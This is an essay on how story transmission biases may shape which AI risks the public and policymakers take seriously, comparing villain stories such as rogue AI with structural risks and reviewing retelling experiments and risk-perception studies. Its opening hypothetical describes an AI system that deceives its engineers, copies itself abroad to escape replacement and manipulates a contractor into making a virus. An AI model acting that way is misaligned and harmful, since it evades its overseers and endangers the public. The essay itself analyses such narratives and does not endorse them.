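# How the way stories spread shapes which AI dangers the public and policymakers believe

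## What the claim says and what would count as a skew

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm in many ways, and the people who study, build and regulate it disagree about which matter most. Some accounts of the danger have a villain, such as a machine that schemes against its makers or a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. Others describe harm without a villain, such as workers losing their livelihoods or institutions slowly handing their decisions to software. Several writers have claimed that people are more likely to believe the villain stories because these are easier to notice, remember and retell, and that dangers without a villain get too little attention as a result.

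Take two accounts of a catastrophe. In one, a company trains an AI system to run its laboratories. The system works out that the engineers mean to replace it, copies itself to rented computers abroad, answers their questions politely for a year, and then releases a virus that it has tricked a contractor into making. In the other, a bank lets an AI system approve its loans because a rival bank already does. Ministries, newspapers and armies do likewise, each for a sensible reason. Thirty years later elections still take place, but no minister understands the budget well enough to change it, and nobody can say who decides what. No one at the bank or in the ministries lied or broke a law. (The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) sets out a danger of this kind at length.)

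Of the two, a listener may well be more likely to repeat the one about the virus a week later, as most people would guess. But that would be evidence about memory, while the claim is about belief, attention and eventually policy.

The claim dates back at least to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias". He argued that if people take their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, they will overrate the futures that make good entertainment. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply this idea to AI, mainly through the example of Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the equally endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They think Skynet tends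 to draw attention away from duller consequences of AI, such as the displacement of workers and the environmental harm from powering AI models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) made a version of the claim in the press, comparing the repetition of alarming AI anecdotes to telling ghost stories around a campfire.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

A threat model describes who or what would cause harm, through which steps, and to whom. In an agentive threat, as in the tale of the virus, a person or an AI system intends the harmful act. In a structural threat, as in the tale of the bank, the harm comes from incentives, competition or many small decisions, and nobody intends it.

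The contrast between agency and structure owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so policy concentrates on the person who misused the technology or the engineer who was careless. They proposed adding a structural perspective. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than which skier set it off. To tell when this perspective is needed, they suggested asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent had behaved differently. Often it would not have been.

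Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On that reading, the railways helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Another of their cases shows that the categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. One can call the death both an accident and a result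 of market competition.

For this reason *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, recommends treating structure as a lens for examining any risk, which means it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post does identify some cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence, including stories in which capable, well-meaning people hand over control step by step because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. People also disagree about how to classify negligence, which fits badly under either accident or misuse. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, a reading that suits the study of stories rather well.

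Who gets blamed for a harm depends partly on how the story is told. A journalist can blame the Uber crash on a reckless engineer or a ruthless market without changing the facts about the car or the victim. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can readily stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme would count it as an accident, because the makers did not intend it, but the usual story has a clearer villain than any other AI danger, the system itself.

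### Why some accounts spread

Researchers in cultural evolution, which treats changes in culture as an evolutionary process, divide the influences on what people copy into two kinds. A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some information because of what it says. A context bias is a tendency to adopt information because of who holds it or how many hold it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between what people copy and whom they copy. Prestige bias, the preference for copying high-status individuals, is a context bias. If the public comes to fear rogue AI because famous scientists have warned of it, the plot of the story may have had little influence.

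Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, follows Eriksson and Coultas in describing three phases that information must pass through: people choose to receive it, they store it in memory and retrieve it, and they choose to pass it on. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from transmission chains, experiments in which each person retells a text to the next and researchers count the losses and changes. A plain chain mostly tests memory, because participants choose neither what they hear nor whether to pass it on. The same content can do well in one phase and badly in another. For example, a reader may pay attention to a disgusting story and remember it, but still decide not to repeat it at dinner. Stubbersfield finds stronger evidence that threatening content has an advantage in attention and memory than in the decision to share. This matters online,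 where people can share a story with a click, without having to recall it.

The five content biases that Stubbersfield reviews concern emotion, threat, social relationships, stereotypes, and ideas that break a few basic assumptions about what kind of thing something is, as a ghost does. None of them is specifically a bias for villains. The virus story and the bank story both contain a threat, but the virus story also has deception between characters, which is social information, and a machine with a mind and a grievance, which breaks assumptions much as a ghost does. So evidence that people attend to threats does not by itself show that villains give a story an advantage. To show that, a study would have to compare a threat that has an agent with a threat that has none.

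### Five links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Accounts with a villain spread better than accounts without one.
2. The stories that people hear about AI carry such villains, and spread for that reason.
3. Exposure to these stories makes the threats in them more credible.
4. Structural threats lose attention as a result.
5. The effect reaches policymakers and alters what they do.

Each of these links can fail while the others hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of being true. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a memory experiment alone is weak grounds for conclusions about what a parliament believes.

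A villain might not help a story spread, at least when the story ends with everyone dying. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, points out that people tend to avoid reminders of their own death and get defensive when they encounter one. People can therefore turn away from such a story before it matters how memorable it is.

Villain stories may also spread for reasons other than their memorable plots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. If more such videos then appear, that would be evidence of organised promotion as much as of memorable plots. Quanta Magazine also suggested a commercial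 motive for an alarming anecdote in OpenAI's safety document for its model GPT-4, observing that a frightening product is good advertising. The anecdote omits the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, which makes the machine look more like an agent than it was.

Exposure need not produce belief. Agar and Vilaça remark that few people who hear a warning about Skynet have to ask what Skynet is, but people can also recognize Dracula without believing he exists. Three measures are easy to confuse. Credibility is thinking a threat likely, concern is feeling worried by it, and priority is wanting governments or companies to deal with it first. A voter might think a rogue AI quite likely, not worry about it, and want action on wages first.

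Whether structural threats lose attention is a separate empirical question. Agar and Vilaça rely on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one thing leaves less for the rest. They extend her idea from one person's attention to humanity's, while granting that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying among themselves and that the pool might grow. A film about a murderous computer could also get somebody to think about AI for the first time, and that person might go on to worry about jobs.

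Agar and Vilaça cite the 2023 conversation in which Elon Musk used Skynet as a starting point to tell Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that superintelligence might arrive soon. This shows that the reference reached a head of government, but not whether it changed any decision.

### Near and distant

Arguments about AI stories often contrast rogue machines with biased hiring software. The two have different villains, but they also differ greatly in timing, because biased software is already causing harm and an AI takeover has not happened. Five familiar threats compare as follows.

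| Threat | Agentive or structural | Near or distant |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Agentive: the system itself | Distant, in its catastrophic form |
| AI-aided bioterrorism | Agentive: a person or group | In between: the motive is old, the means are new |
| Job loss | Structural | Near |
| Biased algorithms | Mostly structural, sometimes plain accident | Near |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Structural | Distant in its outcome, near in its first steps |

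The placements are rough, and the right-hand column will change as the technology improves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call labour displacement structural but describe algorithmic bias as accidental. The table puts bias mainly on the structural side because it often comes from old data and many ordinary design choices, but a case in which an employer knowingly bought a discriminatory system would belong on the other side.

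If people fear rogue AI more than biased algorithms, the cause could be the presence of a villain, the distance in time, or the number of deaths. Agar and Vilaça's contrast between Skynet and job loss doesn't separate these causes either. It is better to compare rogue AI with gradual loss of human influence, since both are distant and both could be enormous. For nearer dangers, one might compare AI-aided fraud, which also has a villain, with biased algorithms.

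How the disaster unfolds is a further complication. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. Villains tend to come with decisive events, but a government that wears down its opponents over decades with automated propaganda is an agentive threat that accumulates. Conversely, one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural cases is sudden. AI helps states track one another's missiles and submarines, each side fears that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government feels pressure to strike first. If listeners remember that story well, perhaps they find the story of the bank dull because it is slow.

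### A skew needs a baseline

A skew is a gap between the belief or attention a threat gets and the amount the evidence warrants. Showing that stories influence people is not enough to establish a skew, because the stories might move people closer to the truth. Agar and Vilaça concede that the film *The Day After Tomorrow* may have brought public worry about climate change closer to the right level, even though it raised interest with a scenario that climate scientists do not take seriously. They acknowledge that they have no estimate of how much worry a hostile superintelligence deserves. Their conclusion that people are prone to overrate this threat therefore rests on the presence of influences other than evidence, which could just as easily correct too little worry as produce too much.

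*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) might provide a baseline. It collects the risks named in existing frameworks, and its March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It classes 35 percent as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional, and the rest as unclear. But the database counts kinds of risk without recording their likelihood or severity, so the even split doesn't show that public worry should also divide evenly. Its "intentional" category also covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which could include a firm replacing its staff to save money, with no malice involved.

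Expert judgement comes closer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. The experts did not reach a consensus, and they showed no clear preference for risks that involve a villain. Vivid material can influence experts too. Overreliance on AI came eighth among their top concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity, and the study gives salience, the ease with which a risk comes to mind, as a possible reason for the difference.

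An experiment can avoid part of this difficulty. Two groups could read about the same hazard, with the same probability and number of victims, but with a culprit in only one version. If the group that reads about the culprit worries more, something besides expected harm is affecting their worry, even if we don't know how much worry is correct. The result would still need careful interpretation, because readers may assume that a culprit, unlike a faulty valve, could try again, and so expect more harm.

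### What follows from a belief's origins

Suppose the baseline is missing but the story of transmission is solid. Some critics of AI risk go straight from there to dismissal. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, records the view that public fear of an existential threat is "culturally conditioned rather than a rational assessment of actual risks". Philosophers call this form of reasoning a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its structure:

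- Causal premise: X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an "off-track" process, one that does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane writes about moral beliefs and natural selection, but the same form of argument can be applied to other beliefs and causes. A philosopher quoted in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (2018) observes that the argument would succeed or fail equally with any other causal explanation that is as plausible and does not presuppose that the belief is true. For AI, p might be "an AI system could escape human control and kill a great many people", and X might be how easily people remember stories with villains.

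The argument works only if the off-track process explains the belief so fully that people would hold it whether or not it were true. It is not enough for the process to have contributed to the belief. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been more musical, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Likewise, a researcher may have first met the idea of rogue AI in a film and later found good reasons for it, which now sustain the belief. The condition is easier to meet for someone who has seen the films and finds the scenario realistic, but has never come across an argument or a test result.

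A successful debunking removes a person's justification for believing a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says of those who warn of an existential threat, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," and then tries to explain the psychological appeal of doom. The explanation may be a good one, but a reader might take it as proof that the warnings are false, which the commentary has assumed.

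Debunking can also undermine both belief in AI dangers and dismissal of them. People who avoid thinking about death have a motive to dismiss warnings of extinction, whether or not the warnings are sound, and "it's only science fiction" is easy to remember. Bostrom argued that correcting for the good-story bias means giving more credence to boring scenarios, such as sudden extinction without heroes or warning, and possibly to existential disaster as a whole. Agar and Vilaça start from much the same observation about films but recommend worrying less about superintelligence.

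We can at least test whether the condition holds. Agar and Vilaça distinguish "intrinsic" causes of worry, which are fresh evidence about a threat, from "extrinsic" ones, such as a well-acted film. If fear of rogue AI rises after a blockbuster and doesn't change when laboratories publish new findings, whether alarming or reassuring, the debunker has a case. If the fear rises and falls with the findings, the story's appeal gives little reason to discount it.

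## Gossip, threats and dull facts in retelling experiments

The first link in the chain is that accounts with a villain spread better than accounts without one. Researchers can test this more directly than the other four links. Psychologists have had people retell stories in laboratories since at least the 1930s and have a fair idea of what survives retelling. But most of their experiments compare broad kinds of content, such as social with non-social or threatening with harmless, so the results apply only indirectly to accounts of scheming machines or of banks that automate their loans.

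### How a chain is run and scored

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran fairly standard transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. The first participant read a news item of five or six sentences and then, on a new screen, rewrote it as if retelling it to a friend. A second participant read only that version and rewrote it in the same way, and a third did the same with the second's version. One item reported an outbreak of disease at the fictional Saint Rika hospital, with 500 cases, the largest in 25 years. In half of the chains the likely source was contaminated faeces in the hospital's toilets, while in the other half people could catch the disease by touching one another. The text was otherwise identical.

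Coders then checked every retelling against a list of nine to eleven pieces of information, such as whether the story still took place in a hospital and whether the hospital still had its name. A retelling earned one point for mentioning a number of cases and another for getting the number right. The score at each step is the share of the list that survives. If one version keeps more of its list than the other, the changed detail presumably helped.

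The strength of the evidence from a retelling experiment depends partly on the number of chains and on how the retellings are scored. The third person in a chain can recall only what the second wrote down, so forty people in ten chains amount to ten independent observations. A coder can require something close to the original wording or accept the gist, and can score the whole story or only the detail that differs between versions. Some of Acerbi's results changed when he scored only that detail.

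### Nancy and her professor

The standard reference for social content is an experiment by Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006). They tested the idea that human intelligence evolved largely to keep track of other people. If so, memory should favour stories about relationships. They took their main character, a student called Nancy, from an older study by Owens and colleagues. Participants in that study read about Nancy making coffee, attending a lecture and visiting a doctor. Those who first learned that she feared she was pregnant by her professor remembered these dull episodes better. Her worry connected the episodes, and a villain's plan might do the same for a list of technical events.

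*Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), an Edinburgh master's dissertation that repeated part of the 2006 study, reprints the original study's texts. In the first experiment, ten chains of four people passed on three short paragraphs: Nancy's affair with her married professor, her studies and career plans, and some facts about the city of Denver. The affair survived best, and the other two did about equally badly. But only the affair had a plot, so in the second experiment Mesoudi and colleagues gave every paragraph a sequence of causes and effects. They also added a fourth paragraph, in which Nancy gets lost on her way to a swimming pool and asks an old man for directions. He doesn't know, so he asks a bus driver, who does. The swimming pool story survived as well as the affair, and both did better than the paragraphs in which people didn't interact.

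The study doesn't support the idea that villains make a story easier to retain. The affair story includes a man who breaks his promise to a pregnant student, while everyone in the swimming pool story is helpful or at worst ignorant, yet participants did not retain the affair story better.

In the second experiment, the paragraph about the physical world described how hot summers dry out Colorado's plants, leading to forest fires whose smoke contributes to global warming, which raises temperatures further. This danger has no culprit, and it builds on itself much as the dangers in structural accounts of AI do. The paragraph survived retelling poorly, but so did one in which Nancy oversleeps and misses a lecture, which involves a person but no real danger. If both fared poorly because they lacked interaction between people, the story of the bank might keep more of its details when told through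 a nervous manager, her rival and a minister than when told as a trend.

The Edinburgh replication casts some doubt even on the social advantage. Forty students in ten chains of four passed on five paragraphs: the affair, the swimming pool, the forest fires, and two in which Nancy acts alone, once failing and once succeeding. She succeeds by being resourceful, for instance by finding a shop's last mushrooms hidden under the lettuce. The affair was again remembered well, but the swimming pool story was remembered badly, and 11 of the 40 participants forgot it altogether. Recall did not clearly differ between social and non-social stories. Nancy's success did not survive significantly better than her failure, although most people who remembered anything of the success remembered how she had managed it.

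The dissertation used five paragraphs, which made the task harder, and counted gist where Mesoudi and colleagues counted something closer to wording. One forgetful person near the start of a chain can also lose a story for everyone after them, so ten chains are weak evidence for either result. Other work leans towards the original finding. Stubbersfield lists further experiments in which social content survived better, including one with political information and one with children. But the dissertation's main objection still holds. Both of the successful paragraphs in 2006 had a goal, an obstacle and a resolution, whereas the story of the missed lecture ended in failure. Stories about villains usually have all three as well, so an effect of the plot could be mistaken for an effect of the villain.

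### Warnings, and the people who give them

Threats are more clearly relevant here than gossip, since every account of AI danger contains one. In an experiment by Blaine and Boyer (2018), which Stubbersfield describes, participants chose which statements about a product to pass on to the next person, and did not have to memorise anything. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) quotes some of the materials, including a set about an imaginary running shoe. Its strap could sprain an ankle (a threat), its fabric might smell (negative, but not a threat), and its makers would analyse the way you run (neutral). Participants were more likely to pass on threats than positive, neutral or other negative statements.

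If people readily pass on a warning about a shoe strap, which has no intentions, then a threat can spread without a villain. A warning about job losses could then benefit from the same preference as a warning about rogue AI.

People also find warnings easier to believe than claims about benefits. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) predicted this bias because wrongly ignoring a warning can do more harm than wrongly heeding one. Someone who ignores a true warning about a poisonous plant may die, while someone who heeds a false one only misses a meal. To test the idea, they worded ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, and told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news. On a scale from 1 to 7, the volunteers rated the hazard versions 4.74 for truth on average, and the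 benefit versions 4.34. A second study found the bias strongest in people who think the world is a dangerous place.

This result concerns credibility, so it is more useful than a memory test for understanding what people believe. The effect raises belief in warnings of every kind, whatever the evidence, which limits its use for debunking any particular one. It could help explain why somebody believes gloomy forecasts about AI more readily than cheerful ones, but not why they fear a machine uprising more than unemployment.

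A warning may also improve the reputation of whoever gives it. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed people pairs of texts, supposedly by two employees describing the same product, and asked which employee seemed more competent. Only one sentence differed in substance. In the description of an Amazon trek, for example, one employee mentioned leeches that can cause serious burns and the other mentioned colourful birds. Of the 111 participants who spent long enough on the texts to have read them, 73 percent chose the employee who mentioned leeches. For a computer program, 69 percent chose the employee who gave a warning, and for a recipe, 56 percent did.

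Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one in three, because "don't know" was an option. Hardly anyone picked it, so one in two is a fairer benchmark, and by that standard the recipe result is weak. The other results hold up, and a second study ruled out the alternative explanation that any bad news makes a speaker seem knowledgeable. When the rival text said something negative but harmless, such as that the Amazon is the poorest region of Brazil, participants still favoured the employee who warned of danger in all three comparisons. In a third study, the advantage disappeared for a seaside resort and a brand of nappies. Boyer and Parren had predicted this because a separate group had judged the two versions to be almost equally dangerous.

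So a scientist who warns about AI may seem more competent partly because of the warning. Outside the laboratory, that makes it hard to separate a story's appeal from the standing of the person who tells it. But the threats in these experiments, such as leeches and damaged hard disks, again involve no intent to harm anyone, and an economist who warns about wages might get the same benefit.

### Remembered better, shared no more

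Acerbi's study is especially helpful because it tested both memory and choice with the same texts. It covered negative, threatening and disgusting content, using one story for each and a matching neutral version. The retelling part involved 1,080 people, in 120 three-person chains for each kind of content. Negative and threatening versions kept more of their information than the neutral ones, but disgusting versions had no reliable advantage.

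Then 1,200 other people read the three stories, each in one version or the other, and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends. In both settings, the negative version raised the odds of sharing by 80 to 90 percent, while the threatening version had no reliable effect. The estimates for threat leaned slightly toward more sharing, so the experiment does not rule out a small advantage. The anonymous group preferred to share the neutral version over the disgusting one. People usually chose not to share, agreeing on 482 of 1,800 occasions when anonymous and 322 of 1,800 with friends.

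People may share a post to look well informed or to show which side they are on, and they don't have to remember it to do so. Acerbi suggests that content could therefore matter less for sharing online than for talking, contrary to what many people assume. If that is right, a memorable villain should help an AI story more when someone retells it from memory, such as over dinner or in an unprepared answer to a minister, than when someone shares it in a feed.

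This result calls for caution because the participants only reported what they would do. They also saw the two versions equally often, whereas a real platform would soon show a slightly more popular version to more people, who could share it in turn. Blaine and Boyer, who also let people choose, did find an advantage for threats. The purpose of sharing may explain the difference. Their participants were helping a friend who wanted to buy the product and could use a warning about ankles, but a reader can do little about an outbreak at a distant hospital. If purpose matters in this way, "your daughter's voice on the phone may be a clone" should spread more easily than "a superintelligence may kill us all", though neither experiment tested this.

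The audience also affects which stories people share. Stubbersfield cites one study in which people preferred to share positive stories with strangers and negative ones with friends, and another in which bad news lost its advantage when the listener was present.

Acerbi also rescored the chains, counting only the detail that differed between the two versions. Negative details kept their advantage, but threatening ones lost theirs, while disgusting ones now did better than their neutral counterparts. People who read the threatening version had remembered somewhat more of the whole story, but there was no sign that they remembered the threat itself better than others remembered the harmless detail in its place. A frightening element might likewise help an AI story survive retelling, even if listeners then forget that element.

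### The teller against the tale

Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, compared prestige bias with several content biases in one experiment. They commissioned two creation myths of about 850 words each, and 163 people in Britain and the United States heard both. One myth was read in Received Pronunciation, the traditional accent of the British upper classes. The other was read in an accent that listeners rate as less prestigious, which was a West Country accent for the British and an inland Southern accent for the Americans. After each myth, the listeners played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold it. Their retellings were not passed on to other people, as they would be in a transmission chain.

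On average, people recalled 14 percent of the statements. Berl and colleagues report each feature's effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The prestigious accent had a ratio of 1.16, which would raise an average statement's chance of recall from 14 percent to about 16. Information relevant to survival had a ratio of 1.86, and biological impossibilities, such as chin hairs that turn into spiders, had a ratio of 7.56. Social and negative emotional content fell in between, and people recalled gossip no better than everyday social content.

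Moral content and statements that broke assumptions about minds gave no advantage in recall, though both are more relevant to villains than the content that did help. In the raw figures, people recalled both less often than plain statements. A villain's guilt is a moral matter, and a scheming machine would seem to break assumptions about minds, so the spider results give little support to the idea that a villain like Skynet makes a story easier to remember.

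A more prestigious accent clearly improved recall only of plain statements and everyday social ones, which had the least interesting content. Perhaps a distinguished spokesperson helps most when the danger is dull. But an accent is a much weaker sign of prestige than a Nobel Prize, and the experiment measured memory, whereas prestige may work mainly by making people believe what they already remember. All the measured influences together, including each listener's working memory, explained only about 11 percent of the variation in recall.

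### Language models as retellers

People increasingly read summaries written by language models, which have their own tendencies in what they keep. In an early test, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT texts from five human experiments, asked for a shorter version, fed the answer back in, and repeated this for three steps. In each experiment, the model's summaries kept more of the content that people also favour: gender stereotypes, bad news, social information, threats, and the biological impossibilities from the creation myths. They also kept more about Nancy's affair than about her trip to the swimming pool, as happened in Edinburgh but not in the original study. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attributed the pattern to the training text, which people wrote from material that earlier people had already filtered.

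That model is long obsolete, and the evidence on others is mixed. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions an experiment in which models, unlike people, strongly favoured factual information. In the nearest recent test, *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara used Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass new texts through chains of 100 steps, with 100 runs for each text. They wrote an announcement of a career change in several emotional versions. After 100 steps, the angry version still read as angry in 94 percent of runs and the anxious one as anxious in 96 percent, while disgust survived in 4 percent. Then they asked the model to pass the message to a human reader. After this last step, only 27 percent of the anxious messages still read as anxious, and more than half had turned hopeful. An alarming story about AI might therefore become milder by the time it reaches a human reader.

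In another experiment, relevant to whether structural threats lose attention, Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a housing policy into one text. They expected one of these, that denser housing would reduce car journeys and therefore emissions, to be weak because it takes several steps of reasoning to follow. On its own, this argument kept 34 percent of its key content over 100 retelling steps. Alongside more obvious arguments about rents and parking, it kept 14 percent. A structural account of AI risk also takes several steps of reasoning to follow and often appears alongside a simpler one. But the pattern was not uniform, and across the eight arguments they tested, on housing and campus speech, the difference between the losses of strong and weak arguments was not statistically significant.

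People add more than models do when they retell a story, a difference that the usual scoring does not show. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared three successive retellings of 116 stories. ChatGPT shortened each story once and then changed little. In the human chains, 55 to 60 percent of the words and concepts were new at every step, although the emotional tone stayed very stable. In one of the original stories, a lonely old man bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. In the second human retelling, the couple argue about politics so much that she prefers to be with her grandson. The third reteller kept this quarrel, which is not in the original.

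### What a small difference adds up to

Most of the differences in these experiments are modest, but they could matter if a story is retold many times. Suppose each detail survives a retelling with probability 0.8 in a version with a villain and 0.7 in a structural version. After *n* retellings, the expected shares of details remaining are 0.8ⁿ and 0.7ⁿ, so the ratio between them, (0.8/0.7)ⁿ, grows with each retelling.

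| Retellings | Villain version keeps | Structural version keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 51% | 34% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11% | 3% | 3.8 |

The ratio of 3.8 reflects a small absolute difference, because ten retellings leave little of either story for people to believe. If each version starts with 20 details, one keeps about two of them and the other keeps, on average, about half a detail.

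Both probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that every detail is equally likely to be lost, details survive independently, the rate of loss stays constant, nobody adds or restores anything, each person hears the story from one other person, and everybody passes it on. In the human chains run by Breithaupt and colleagues, people did add material. The rate of loss also changed when Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details of a news article. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at around nine. If both versions stopped losing details after the third retelling, the ratio would stay at 1.5 however far the story went.

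The results change even more when people hear a story from more than one source. Eriksson and Coultas, whose work the Edinburgh dissertation describes, found that stories lost less when each participant received them from two people. Suppose everyone in a large population hears the story from two members of the previous round. If a share *p* of that round has a given detail, a listener hears it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², and then keeps it with probability *r*, which is 0.8 or 0.7 as before. The share of people who have the detail settles at 2 − 1/*r*, which is 75 percent for the villain version and 57 percent for the structural one. The ratio between the two shares never rises above about 1.3. A villain's advantage in memory might therefore matter a good deal for a rumour that passes from one person to the next, but much less for a story that people keep hearing from many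 sources, as they now do with AI.

### Social content is not the same as a villain

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a story survives retelling better when a character intends the harm, or to follow a story about AI risk along a chain of retellings. Chains about technological risks such as nuclear power are closer in subject. The general experiments can't settle these questions indirectly, because a story can have plenty of social content without a villain, as the swimming pool story does, or a villain with almost no social content, such as a machine that quietly copies itself from server to server.

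The most suggestive detail comes from a chain experiment by Bebbington and colleagues (2017), one of those that Acerbi and Stubbersfield repeated with ChatGPT. In it a traveller sees a man take an old woman's bag. He could be helping her or robbing her. People, and later the model, mostly resolved such ambiguous details in the negative direction as they retold the story, which would make the man a thief. That is a villain who was not clearly there at the start. But the helper acts on purpose just as the thief does, so the result suggests a pull towards bad agents over good ones and leaves open whether people prefer an agent to an accident. (The proposed intentionality bias, a readiness to see ambiguous acts as deliberate, is about that second question.)

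To answer this question, a retelling chain would need two versions of one AI disaster with the same characters, conversations, plot and number of deaths. In one version, the system releases the virus because it wants its operators gone. In the other, it does so because somebody entered the wrong setting. Coders would score the whole story and the changed sentence separately, and a second group would say whether they would share the story. If the version with the wrong setting did as well as the one with the hostile system, the virus story's advantage would come from its plot and characters, which an account of a danger without a culprit can also have.

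## Nuclear power and triclosan: how a technological risk changes when people pass it on

Nuclear power has more in common with AI than a student's love affair or a faulty running shoe does. It is a complicated technology that few people have seen from the inside, experts and the public disagree about how dangerous it is, and it can cause disasters that nobody intended. Psychologists have studied the fear of it since the 1970s. More recently, some have run retelling chains about nuclear power and triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, which show how retelling changes news of a technological danger.

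### Dread and the unknown

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked experts and three groups of lay people to compare the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Participants rated the safest item 10 and the others in proportion. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused per year, while the lay groups' ratings did so only loosely.

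Lay people seem to have been thinking about a possible disaster more than about an ordinary year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year turned out to be a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same decade, put the toll of the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the coming year. (That figure leaves out later deaths from cancer, which respondents may have had in mind.)

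The same groups also rated each hazard on nine traits. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable trait. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed much milder. Because many of the traits were correlated, Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few dimensions behind the ratings. They found two, which researchers now usually call "dread risk" and "unknown risk". People see a dread risk as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, and an unknown risk as unfamiliar, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) revisited a 1978 study of this kind and found that dread had more influence than in the original, and that dread now depended more on whether people choose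 the risk and can control it.

None of the traits that made nuclear power stand out concerns anybody's intentions. Slovic and his colleagues could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the deaths people expected in normal and disastrous years, without asking whether anyone meant the harm. But the hazards on their list were mostly things like surgery, swimming and power mowers, and handguns were a rare case where someone might intend the harm, so the study could hardly have shown whether people fear a risk more when there is a villain behind it.

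### Stations that amplify

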